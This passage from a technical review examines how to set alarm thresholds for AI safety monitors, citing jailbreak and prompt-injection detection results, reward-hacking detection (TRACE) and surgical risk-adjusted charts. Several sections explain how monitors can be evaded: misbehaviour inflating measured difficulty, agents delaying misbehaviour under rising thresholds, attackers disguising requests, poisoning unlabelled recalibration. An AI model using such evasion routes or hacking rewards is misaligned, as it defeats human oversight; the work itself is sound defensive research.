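| AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| PAIR, in which another model refines the prompt | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all 12 families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

The AUROC was at least 0.85 for every attack and model in the first four rows, and 0.942 for SAA on Llama-2. The detection rate for SAA on Llama-2 was 11.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a false-alarm rate of 7.6%. Nearly all of these attacks had scores in a narrow band just below the threshold. When scores are this close together, a small calibration error can change the detection rate from almost zero to almost 100%.

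With a 1% target, none of the four internal monitors detected more than 41.6% of attacks on average for any model. These figures count attack prompts, whether or not the attack would have produced anything harmful.

An operator can't set a separate threshold for each attack family, because nobody knows which family a prompt belongs to until someone has recognised the attack. The operator could set thresholds by language instead, which might help with the Zulu attacks if harmless Zulu prompts also have low scores.

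### Agents and long sessions

Gao found a similar failure in agents that had read planted instructions. The calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark, AgentDojo, but involved different user tasks. With a target false-alarm rate of 10% and 100 harmless calibration cases, the probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). The rate was 20.0% for a monitor based on visible text, and the same for the probe and that monitor combined.

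These results are further from what was expected than a comparison with the 10% limit suggests. Gao required 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would be at most 10%, so the chosen threshold should have flagged only about 5% of harmless cases on average. He calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%.

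Alarms also clustered by tool. With a 5% target, the text-based monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in AgentDojo's Slack suite, which simulates a workplace messaging service. That was 14.3% of the harmless Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of harmless cases overall. All the correct detections at this target were also in the Slack suite. But two false alarms are weak evidence that Slack tasks are harder to judge.

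Alfano and colleagues built some conditioning into their cyber-misuse monitor from the start. They divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and set thresholds in two steps:

1. Choose one threshold for users' requests and another for the model's assistance, so that each flags 5% of harmless chunks of its own kind.
2. Raise or lower both thresholds by the same amount until at most 5% of harmless validation sessions contain an alarm.

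The final thresholds are b_r + δ and b_a + δ, where b_r and b_a are the thresholds from the first step and δ is the shared adjustment. On new sessions, the monitor flagged 10.5% of harmless request chunks and 10.9% of harmless assistance chunks, so the two roles remained well balanced. Both rates are above 5% mainly because they include harmless chunks from harmful sessions. The monitor flagged 21.0% of those chunks, compared with 0.80% of chunks in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers inspected the flagged chunks from harmful sessions that had been labeled harmless, many seemed to be harmful, so labeling mistakes probably inflate the 21.0%.

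The overall false-alarm rate transferred well to test sessions from the same mix of sources, but the rates for individual sources did not.

| Harmless traffic | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All test sessions | 5.44% |
| Synthetic sessions from automated red teaming | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Sessions from Handshake, a data vendor | 9.64% |
| Sessions from Gray Swan, a security company | 19.30% |
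| Real coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Single cybersecurity questions | 5.73% |

The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, so the true value could easily be much closer to the others. The difference between synthetic and deployment sessions is clearer, so a threshold calibrated only on synthetic data may not hold in deployment.

The low false-alarm rate for coding sessions isn't necessarily a fault. If an operator lowered the coding threshold until the monitor flagged 5% of harmless sessions, it would catch more misuse but also interrupt about nine times as many programmers, so few operators would want equal false-alarm rates here.

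Longer sessions provide more chances for a false alarm, so Alfano and colleagues also split the 3,217 coding sessions into six groups by length. In sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, their probe raised fewer false alarms than two alternative probe designs. But only about 18 sessions (0.56%) set off an alarm, too few to measure reliably how the rate depends on length. The data don't show whether a threshold that rises with session length would help.

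### Three reasons a threshold fails

These failures may occur because the harmless scores have shifted, because there is too little calibration data, or because harmful and harmless cases overlap too much. Separate thresholds fix only one of these problems. Gao distinguishes the three, and his four tests include examples of each. The table uses the activation probe's results with a 10% target.

| What the probe predicts | Harmless calibration cases | Actual false-alarm rate | Detection rate | Main problem |
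|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 2.0% | 65% | Overlapping scores |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 8.7% | 78% | Overlap, mainly at a stricter 5% target |
| Whether an agent will follow planted instructions | 100 | 18.7% | 53% | Shifted scores |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 23 | No threshold set | None | Too little data |

When the scores of harmless cases have shifted, an operator can recalibrate the threshold for the new traffic or keep a separate one for it. Separate thresholds work if the operator can recognise that kind of traffic as each case arrives and has harmless examples of it. An operator can't set one in advance for a kind of traffic that nobody anticipated.

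When there is too little data, as in the web-agent test, splitting it among groups makes the shortage worse. Even with more data, the monitor may not be useful. In the refusal test, Gao used more of the data for calibration, but the detection rate still fell short of his 80% requirement.

When violations and harmless cases receive overlapping scores, separating them requires a better monitor. Sadhu and colleagues built an extreme example from 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, in which each scenario breaks one rule and complies with the other. The shipped classifiers they tested performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. A separate threshold for each rule wouldn't help a monitor that ignores the rule, because the scenario with the higher score is a violation under one rule and harmless under the other. A language model that reasoned step by step reached an AUROC of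 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets, so the inputs contained the information needed for a correct decision.

Changing a monitor to catch one kind of attack can make it miss others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA attacks, then recalibrated the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding a second monitor may be safer. The simple check for improbable text caught every SAA attack on three of the four models with a 1% target, although it missed most attacks written in fluent language.

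*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) describes a case where overlap and context are harder to separate. The monitor is meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. It measures how closely an agent's reply resembles the documents the agent has read, and treats close resemblance as a sign that the agent is passing on a planted instruction.

In a chain of email agents built on the model GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 replies carried an instruction that the next two agents followed. At its default threshold, the monitor caught 11 of the 19 and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Xiao then calibrated a stricter threshold that flagged none of 192 other legitimate replies. When the wording of the requests and the format of the documents changed, the new threshold flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies and caught one of the 19. In an earlier experiment, where calibration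 and test replies came from the same request templates, the threshold raised no false alarms but missed all 13 replies that spread the instruction.

The overlap comes partly from pooling different tasks. Of the 70 false alarms at the default threshold, 68 came from tasks where the user asked the agent to quote or reuse a document. None came from the 48 ordinary acknowledgements of a message, and the planted instructions all appeared in acknowledgement tasks. Keeping the default threshold for acknowledgements and setting a much higher one for quotation would therefore have caught 11 of the 19 with no false alarms on those 48 replies. That would be a benefit of conditioning on context, but zero false alarms in 48 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, and the same rule would probably miss an instruction planted in a quotation task.

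To find out which problem they have, operators can first check whether the false-alarm rate on new traffic is higher than chance would explain. If it is, they can recalibrate on a sample of that traffic as large as the original calibration set. If the false-alarm rate then returns to the target and detection stays high, the scores had shifted. If detection falls sharply, the remaining problem is overlap, although operators may want to check whether the overlap comes from mixing groups, as in Xiao's experiment.

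### How AI companies set their thresholds

The published accounts of production monitors mostly describe one threshold per monitor, combined with further checks on suspicious cases.

At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several systems on WildChat to flag at most 0.1% of conversations. In production, the older two-classifier design refused 0.073% of traffic, a single classifier that reads the whole exchange refused 0.038%, and a two-stage version refused 0.036%. The thresholds therefore transferred well on average, erring toward fewer refusals. These averages don't show which users were refused. The team also found that a linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

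In the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and the second to limit refusals. In their final system, a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier. The system then decides whether to refuse based on a combination of the two scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on validation data. The validation set contained only short prompts, but they deliberately added long documents, multi-turn conversations and new jailbreaks to the test set. Testing on different data shows before deployment whether the threshold transfers.

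They also tested a system with two thresholds on the probe's score. It lets a prompt through if the score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. Consulting the language model on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either monitor alone. Another version had a lower error than the language model alone, at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. A system like this gives hard cases more scrutiny instead of a more lenient threshold, and the operator doesn't have to estimate difficulty separately. It still fails if hard cases score outside the middle range.

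Cunningham and colleagues describe how OpenAI conditions its monitoring on topic. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns a high-risk area such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute examines only the messages the first one flags. This is an extreme form of conditioned threshold, because a message the first classifier labels off-topic can't set off an alarm.

According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, OpenAI's internal monitoring uses classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it generates. Automated investigators examine anything unusual, and high-priority alerts go straight to staff. If the staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. A false alarm that reaches staff can therefore stop work, which makes it far more disruptive than one that only starts an automated investigation.

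### Recalibrating as traffic changes

A threshold that suits today's traffic can become outdated as users find new applications or the company updates the model. A probe needs particular attention after an update because the activations it reads may change. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe from ten labelled pairs for each of four fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, and its AUROC fell by at most 0.006. They also needed separate labelled cases to set each new threshold.

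To recalibrate, an operator collects recent harmless cases, scores them and applies the rank rule again. If all traffic shares one threshold, recalibrating can reduce detection in groups that haven't changed. In the running example, when hard cases grow from 20% to 40% of traffic, the operator has to raise the fixed threshold from 2.77 to about 3.00 to restore a 1% false-alarm rate, and detection of harmful easy cases falls from 59% to 50%. With separate thresholds for easy and hard cases, the operator would not have had to change either one.

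Recalibration can also happen continuously. Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). For a monitor, it starts with the target false-alarm rate α and keeps a working rate α_t, which determines the current threshold. After each harmless case, it updates the working rate:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the case set off a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. A false alarm lowers the working rate, which raises the threshold. Each harmless case that doesn't set off an alarm lowers the threshold slightly.

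With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, one false alarm cuts the working rate from 1% to about 0.5%, and it takes 99 quiet cases to undo the change. Over T harmless cases, the actual false-alarm rate differs from α by at most

(1 − α + γ) / (γ × T)

if the working rate starts at α and α is below 50%. This holds for any sequence of cases, so the method doesn't need exchangeability. But the limit is loose at first. With the same settings, it takes about 199,000 harmless cases to guarantee that the average is within 0.1 percentage points of the target. The guarantee also covers only the average over time and over all traffic. A week with too many false alarms can offset a week with too few, and one group can still receive most of them.

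The update requires knowing which cases were harmless. This is manageable for false alarms, because people can review the alarms and, when harm is rare, the operator can treat cases that raised no alarm as harmless with little error. If reviews take days, though, the threshold adjusts days late.

Controlling misses this way is much harder. If 0.05% of messages are harmful and the monitor catches 90% of them, about one message in 20,000 is a miss, and reviewers would have to find it among the messages that raised no alarm. An adaptive threshold can therefore hold the false-alarm rate steady while detection gets worse without anyone noticing.

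Calibrating without labels creates another risk, because harmful messages in the data push the threshold up. A wave of attacks could therefore make the monitor less sensitive when the operator needs it most. Someone could also push up an adaptive threshold by sending many harmless messages that look like attacks. An operator can guard against both by limiting how far the threshold can move without a person's approval.

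### The missing comparison

The evidence that thresholds need to suit the traffic is strong, but it doesn't show that they should depend on difficulty. No published study appears to compare a fixed threshold with a difficulty-conditioned one on the same safety monitor, using the same scores and the same overall false-alarm rate. The closest experiments, described earlier, were about selecting correct answers or deciding when a model should abstain. The robot studies compared fixed and moving thresholds on the same scores, but the moving thresholds changed with time rather than difficulty, and the results conflicted.

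Researchers could run a first test without building a new monitor, because Tehabsim and colleagues have published their code and evaluation data. They could sort the harmless prompts by a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the suspicion score, calibrate a fixed and a conditioned threshold on those prompts, and compare their detection rates for each attack family. Running the SAA attacks with and without their suffix would show whether a suffix that changes the suspicion score also changes the estimated difficulty.

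## Can difficulty be measured without hiding misbehaviour?

Operators who deploy a difficulty-conditioned threshold and researchers who test one both need a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the suspicion score. The available measures mostly capture how hard a task is for a model to solve. Difficulty has that meaning below, except in the running example, where it still means how hard a case is for the monitor to judge. The two can differ, so an operator should first check whether the suspicion scores of harmless cases rise or fall with the chosen measure. If they don't, there is no reason to condition the threshold on it.

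### Five ways to measure difficulty

| Measure | Available before the output? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Yes, for tasks that people have already rated or attempted | A lot of people's time, and new requests have no label |
| Success rate over repeated attempts | Only for tasks the model has attempted before | Several full runs per task and a way to check the answers |
| Item response model | Yes, if it predicts difficulty from the task's description | Past results for many tasks and models |
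| Reference model's score | Yes, if the reference model runs first | At least one extra model call per request |
| Probe on activations | Yes, at the end of the prompt | Labelled tasks for training, then almost no computing |

A probe that takes little compute can predict human difficulty ratings well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 problems from a maths competition, with difficulty ratings based on how secondary-school students had done. They trained probes on the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order. The correlation for problem length was only 0.15.

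Predicting the model's own success rate was harder, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. The probes also got worse as the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on maths problems rose from 86.6% at the low reasoning setting to 92.0% at the high setting, but the probe's AUROC for predicting success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information about success was still present.

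Human difficulty is easier to read from activations than difficulty for the model, but Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probes predicted the model's failures better than human ratings did at every reasoning setting. An earlier paper, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* by Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), covered 60 models and also found human difficulty easier to read. The best correlation was 0.88 for difficulty based on human results and 0.58 for difficulty based on language models' results, although the two figures come from different sets of problems. The probe for model-based difficulty got worse as they trained a small maths model with reinforcement learning, so an operator would have to recheck such a probe after each update.

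Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate difficulty and ability together. The simplest version is

Pr(the model solves the task) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The formula attributes part of a weak model's failure to its low ability, so a task doesn't count as hard just because only weak models have tried it. A second model can predict a new task's difficulty from the task's features. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a system of this kind by Ge and colleagues, which predicted success on unseen software-repair tasks with an AUROC of 0.841, or 0.786 when it used only the problem statement.

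Other models' results can predict failure even more accurately. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of facts that language models fail to recall, used the average failure rate of five other models on each question. This predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model's own activations. But checking whether the other models failed requires the right answer, which isn't available for most live requests. Salem and colleagues used a reference model's confidence in its own answer, which can be measured without knowing the right one.

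### How errors in the measure blur the threshold

A success rate estimated from K attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the true rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues made 50 attempts per problem with the smaller models but five with GPT-OSS-20B, because of the cost. For a problem that a model solves half the time, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 50 attempts and 22 points with five. Noisy labels may therefore explain some of the weaker results for GPT-OSS-20B.

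Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that a model with a true success rate of 50% has a 31% chance of succeeding on at least three of four attempts. Bulut raised the number of attempts to eight for 148 cases in which a small model had succeeded on one to three of four. Of the 148 cases, 55 turned out to be nearly unsolvable, 38 were mostly solvable and 55 were still in between.

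Chance variation in measured success rates makes a continuous threshold too flat. Suppose true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and suspicion scores for harmless runs change linearly with the true rate. A line fitted to rates measured from five attempts would have a slope about 26% too small. With 50 attempts, the slope would be about 3% too small.

Separate thresholds have the same problem. Suppose the operator of the monitor in the running example puts 10% of easy cases in the hard group and 10% of hard cases in the easy group. Calibrating each group to a 1% false-alarm rate then gives thresholds of about 2.41 and 3.19, closer together than the correct 2.33 and 3.33. Harmless cases that are really hard have a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, which is better than the 3.9% under the fixed threshold, but people whose hard cases are put in the easy group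 face a rate of 8%. If the labels were random, both thresholds would be 2.77, the same as the fixed threshold.

Probes also introduce error because their readings depend on the training examples. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) refitted a difficulty probe on random subsets of 125 problems and found that its AUROC varied by about 0.08 around an average of 0.815. Surface features of the problems explained about half of the variation in the probe's readings. Errors that depend on the monitored system's behaviour are much more dangerous than random errors, which only move a conditioned threshold back towards a fixed one.

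### Groups built from the monitor's own score

The suspicion score itself is the easiest measure of difficulty to obtain, but using it to set thresholds makes the monitor flag some cases while passing others that are more suspicious. Suppose harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution, and an operator labels the lowest third easy, the middle third medium and the highest third hard, then sets a threshold for each group that gives a 1% false-alarm rate. The threshold for the easy group is about −0.44, just below the top of its range at −0.43, and the threshold for the hard group is about 2.71. A case that scores −0.435 therefore sets off an alarm, while one that scores 2.5 does not.

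The overall false-alarm rate is 1%, as intended. But if harmful cases score 3 on average, the monitor detects 61% of them, compared with 75% for a single threshold of 2.33. The false alarms in the lower two groups are wasted because the monitor's own scores suggest those cases are harmless.

Salem and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they calibrated a threshold on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. As before, the aim was for at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong. They first sorted questions by the same uncertainty score that the threshold applies to. Every question in the hard group therefore had a higher score than any question used to set the threshold, so the system was bound to answer none of them. It made no errors on the hard questions, which looks perfectly safe, but only because it never answered them.

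A repeat of the test used a different model's score to measure difficulty. Some hard questions now had low uncertainty scores, so the system answered them, and 23.3% of Qwen3-4B's answers were wrong, more than twice the limit. The earlier, circular measure had hidden this error rate.

Recalibrating on the hard questions doesn't always help. In the groups based on the system's own score, no threshold calibrated on hard questions met the 10% limit, so the system answered nothing. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the models' high error rate on those questions. The system also answered nothing when the hard group's calibration was applied to easy questions, although a threshold calibrated on easy questions let it answer all of them with an error rate of 0.8%.

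Partial circularity is easier to overlook. For maths problems, Ye and colleagues measured difficulty by a verifier's average score over five sampled answers, so each answer contributed a fifth of the difficulty used to judge it. This works for picking a correct answer among several. But suppose a monitor's threshold rises by one point for each point of average suspicion across the five answers. If one answer became three points more suspicious, the threshold would rise by 0.6. If all five did, it would rise by three, and the monitor would be no more likely to raise an alarm than before.

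### When misbehaviour changes the measured difficulty

A difficulty measure can hide misbehaviour even when it is separate from the suspicion score. Suppose an operator measures a task's difficulty by how many steps the agent takes. Long runs count as hard and get an alarm threshold of 3.33, while short runs count as easy and get 2.33. This measure classifies every harmless run correctly. But an agent that secretly does something else as well takes extra steps, so 80% of harmful runs on easy tasks count as hard and get the higher threshold.

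| Rule for harmful runs on easy tasks | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, difficulty recorded before the run | 75% |
| One fixed threshold of 2.77 | 59% |
| Separate thresholds, difficulty measured by steps taken | 45% |

As before, harmful runs on easy tasks score 3 on average. Only a fifth of them still count as easy, and the monitor catches 75% of those and 37% of the rest. Conditioning the threshold on the number of steps is worse than not conditioning it. An operator who checked only the false-alarm rates would find exactly 1% in each group, because only harmful runs are misclassified.

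Adjusting the threshold for measured difficulty is over-adjustment if the misbehaviour itself has changed that measurement. In the extreme case, misbehaviour raises both the suspicion score and the threshold by three points, and the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate.

Misbehaviour can also make a task look easy. If a model passes a coding task by tampering with the tests, its success rate on that task may be close to 100%. Under the thresholds in the running example, this would happen to help detection, since easy tasks have the lower threshold. But it would hinder a monitor that flags suspiciously quick solutions, because a quick solution to an apparently easy task looks normal.

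A fall in detection after conditioning doesn't prove over-adjustment, because the monitor may have been measuring little except difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which the same agent attempted two software tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but it can't distinguish a successful run from a failed run of the same task.

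The same pattern appeared in much larger sets of runs. Predictors given only the difficulty reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 across tasks and exactly 0.5 within them. Monitors using the early part of a run, including published ones, reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks, although they improved later in the run. Bulut found much the same for maths. After the first four tokens, his reconstruction of a published probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them. These studies predict failure, and misbehaviour may leave clearer traces. But their method would also suit a safety monitor, because repeated runs of one task hold difficulty constant without anyone having to measure it. An operator can then see whether the monitor separates harmful runs from harmless ones on the same task.

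### Unusually little reasoning as a warning sign

Effort could serve as a measure of difficulty because hard problems usually take more of it, but in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used it as the suspicion score. Their method, TRACE, looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They reasoned that a model cheats when cheating is easier than solving the problem, so a cheating model should have its answer ready early, even if it writes a long and plausible chain of reasoning.

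TRACE cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points and makes it answer immediately. At each point it estimates the expected reward, in maths by sampling five answers. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning used. Here are three invented cases:

| Case | Expected reward after 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the reasoning | TRACE score |
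|---|---|---|
| Honest answer to a hard problem | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0.26 |
| Honest answer to an easy problem | 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 |
| Cheating on a hard problem | 0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.98 |

Wang and colleagues built flaws into maths and coding tasks and trained models until they exploited them. In one maths version, the correct answer appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the scoring accepted any negative number as correct. To label the cheating, they removed the flaw or gave a wrong hint and checked whether the model then failed.

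The threshold was the initial model's average TRACE score, before the training that taught it to cheat. The paper compares TRACE with language models that read the written reasoning, and reports F1 gains of over 65% in maths and over 30% in coding. In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in maths, while the reasoning monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

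These results support TRACE for ranking answers, but they provide less support for its threshold. The threshold is the initial model's average score, which doesn't cap the false-alarm rate as a high quantile would. If that model's scores were spread evenly around their average, half of them would be above the threshold. The F1 score also depends on the share of test examples that involve cheating, which would probably be far lower in real traffic.

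The other weakness is that the score also depends on difficulty. In the table, an honest answer to an easy problem scores almost as high as cheating. Wang and colleagues say their method suits tasks that need extended reasoning and works less well when a model can guess or solve the problem at once, as with multiple-choice questions. Training can also teach a model to keep writing after it has found the answer, which raises the score without any cheating. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect by comparing the trained and initial models on questions known to have no flaws.

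A separate threshold for each level of difficulty might help, but the measure of difficulty would have to come from the initial model or another outside source. If it came from the trained model's own success rate, problems on which the model cheats would look easy. High TRACE scores are normal on easy problems, so the monitor could miss the cheating.

Even the initial model is a safe baseline only if it doesn't cheat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one that already exploits hints would raise the threshold and make TRACE less sensitive. For example, if three quarters of its answers scored 0.26 and the rest were cheating and scored 0.98, the average would be 0.44 instead of 0.26. They proposed calibrating on a small set of examples believed to be free of flaws, or using percentiles, but tested neither.

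### How surgeons' charts allow for risk

Hospitals that monitor surgeons have the same problem, since a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths even when operating well. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from one operation to the next and signals when the total passes a limit. According to *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*, the standard chart may signal because the mix of patients has changed, even if the surgeon's performance hasn't. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) introduced a version that adjusts for each patient's preoperative risk.

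Let p be the patient's predicted probability of death, and suppose the chart should detect a rise in the odds of death by a factor of R. Each operation adds

- ln(R / (1 − p + R × p)) if the patient dies
- ln(1 / (1 − p + R × p)) if the patient survives

The total never goes below zero. The amounts added and subtracted are log-likelihood ratios, like those in the running test for long sessions, so the chart keeps one alarm limit while the weight of each outcome depends on the predicted risk. With R = 2, a death adds 0.67 if the predicted risk was 2% and 0.51 if it was 20%. A survival subtracts 0.02 at 2% risk and 0.18 at 20%.

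The adjustment can reverse the result. Suppose a surgeon performs as expected on patients with a 20% risk of death. A chart that assumes a 5% risk for everyone would rise by 0.09 per operation on average and reach a limit of 4.5 after about 50 operations. The adjusted chart tends to fall by 0.04 per operation, so it stays near zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, compared the adjusted CUSUM with the variable life adjusted display, which also tracks surgical results case by case. In simulations, the adjusted CUSUM was better at detecting changes in the rate of adverse events.

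The chart is reliable only if the recorded risk is right. Suppose patients have a true risk of 10%, and the surgeon's results worsen until the odds of death double. With the correct risk, the chart rises by 0.03 per operation on average. If the hospital has recorded the risk as 20%, the chart falls by 0.06 per operation on average, and an alarm is unlikely. The opposite error would penalise a good surgeon. If the true risk is 20% but is recorded as 10%, the chart rises by an average of 0.04 per operation even though nothing is wrong. A surgeon who fills in the risk factors for their own patients can easily avoid an alarm by exaggerating them.

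When difficulty is measured also matters. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* defines risk adjustment as allowing for characteristics the patient had before surgery, such as age, weight and blood pressure. Adjusting for blood loss or the length of the operation would be over-adjustment, because a careless surgeon can increase both.

Bad performance can also become part of a baseline. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* describes a chart that estimated each patient's chance of survival and adjusted it for recent performance. This gives patients a realistic estimate of their chances if they have an operation today. But if results decline and stay poor, the decline is gradually built into the baseline. Recalibrating a monitor on unlabelled traffic carries the same risk.

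### Conditioning on facts fixed beforehand

Risk-adjusted charts suggest that when an AI monitor's threshold is meant to equalise false alarms, it should depend only on facts fixed before the monitored system acts. The threshold can therefore use the text and language of the original request, the tools the operator has provided and a reference model's estimate of difficulty, but not the number of steps, the length of the reasoning or the success of the current run.

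A probe on the monitored model's activations is a borderline case. At the end of the first prompt, the model hasn't yet produced anything, but by the tenth step of a task, the prompt contains the model's earlier outputs, which can change the probe's difficulty reading. The operator should therefore record the difficulty at the start and keep that value for the whole task.

Thresholds that rise during a session also break the rule if the system controls how long the session lasts. An agent that waited before misbehaving would face a much higher threshold. A single fixed threshold on the session's highest score gives the agent no such reason to wait.

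Facts that arise during a run can still be evidence of misbehaviour. If harmful runs tend to take more steps, a risk estimate trained on both harmful and harmless runs can assign more risk to longer runs. A threshold conditioned on length but calibrated only on harmless runs instead requires more suspicious behaviour to trigger an alarm on a long run. An operator with too few harmful examples to train the risk estimate should condition the threshold only on facts fixed before the system started, though users may have disguised some of them.

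## When users can choose their context

If a threshold depends only on facts fixed before the system starts, the system can't influence it, but the user can. Users choose the topic, language and wording of their requests, and they can describe themselves however they like. When one kind of request gets a more lenient threshold, people who want to misuse the system have a reason to disguise their requests as that kind.

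This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. The operator sets a threshold t_g for each group g, and the attacker then picks a group. An attacker who knows the detection rates picks the group with the lowest one, so the operator's goal is to

maximise the lowest D_g(t_g), subject to Σ w_g × F_g(t_g) ≤ α

D_g is the detection rate in group g, F_g is the group's false-alarm rate, w_g is the group's share of harmless traffic, and α is the false-alarm budget.

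If scores vary smoothly, the best thresholds give every group the same detection rate. Otherwise the operator could raise the threshold in a well-guarded group and use the false alarms this saves to lower the threshold in the worst-guarded one. Overall detection can't fall below the worst group's rate, however attackers divide themselves among the groups.

### What an attacker would choose in the running example

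As before, harmful and harmless scores both rise with difficulty in case A, and only harmless scores rise in case B. The false-alarm budget is still 1%. The "best pair" is the one that detects the most harm when harm is evenly split and attackers don't switch contexts.

| Case | Rule | Thresholds, easy and hard | Detection, easy | Detection, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed threshold | 2.77 and 2.77 | 59% | 89% |
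| A | Equal false-alarm rates | 2.33 and 3.33 | 75% | 75% |
| A | Best pair | 2.47 and 3.00 | 70% | 84% |
| B | Fixed threshold | 2.77 and 2.77 | 59% | 59% |
| B | Equal false-alarm rates | 2.33 and 3.33 | 75% | 37% |
| B | Best pair | 2.56 and 2.90 | 67% | 54% |

In case A, equal false-alarm rates are the best defence. The higher threshold for hard requests doesn't help an attacker, because harmful hard requests also score higher. Attackers can exploit the fixed threshold by sticking to easy requests. In case B, the objection to lenient thresholds is correct, and the fixed threshold is best.

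Compared with the best pair of thresholds, guarding against attackers who move lowers detection by only about two percentage points if they stay evenly split, and raises it by about five if they all move to the weaker group.

When harmful scores have the same spread in both groups, the threshold should rise with difficulty by the same amount as harmful scores. The harmless scores determine only how high the common detection rate can be. If harmful hard requests scored 3.5 on average, halfway between the two cases, the best thresholds would be about 2.48 for easy requests and 2.98 for hard ones, with 70% detection in both groups. The detection rate in the worse group would be 59% under the fixed threshold and 57% under equal false-alarm rates.

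Maximising the worst group's detection rate can be a bad idea if the monitor is very weak in one group. Suppose harmful hard requests score only 2 on average. The thresholds that maximise the worst group's rate are then about 3.65 for easy requests and 2.65 for hard ones, and the monitor detects 26% of harmful requests in each group. The fixed threshold would detect 59% of harmful easy requests and 22% of harmful hard ones. Losing 33 percentage points on easy requests to gain four on hard ones makes sense only if at least about 90% of attackers would send hard requests. Improving the monitor on hard requests would help far more.

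Equalising detection also requires harmful examples from every group, and small samples can mislead the operator. Suppose a monitor detects exactly 75% of harmful examples in each of 20 groups, and the operator tests it on 50 such examples per group. The lowest measured rate will be about 64% on average, by chance. An operator who lowered that group's threshold would cause more false alarms to correct a difference that doesn't exist.

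### When moving has a price

These calculations assume that an attacker can move between groups without effort and do just as much harm in either. That is probably too pessimistic for many contexts, because someone who disguises a request may get a less useful answer, and translating a long task takes effort.

Suppose a harmful hard request in case B does half the damage of a harmful easy one. The operator should equalise the expected damage, which is the miss rate times the damage from a miss, across the two kinds of request. The best thresholds are about 2.40 for easy requests, where detection is 73%, and 3.12 for hard ones, where it is 45%. The attacker can expect 27% of the damage that an undetected easy request would do, compared with 31% under equal false-alarm rates and 41% under the fixed threshold. A modest reduction in damage from switching to hard requests is therefore enough to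 make the fixed threshold the worst of these three rules.

### Personal thresholds for email filters

*Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015) solves a fuller version of this game. In spear phishing, an attacker sends malicious emails to carefully chosen people. The attacker chooses a victim rather than a type of request, but the problem has the same structure.

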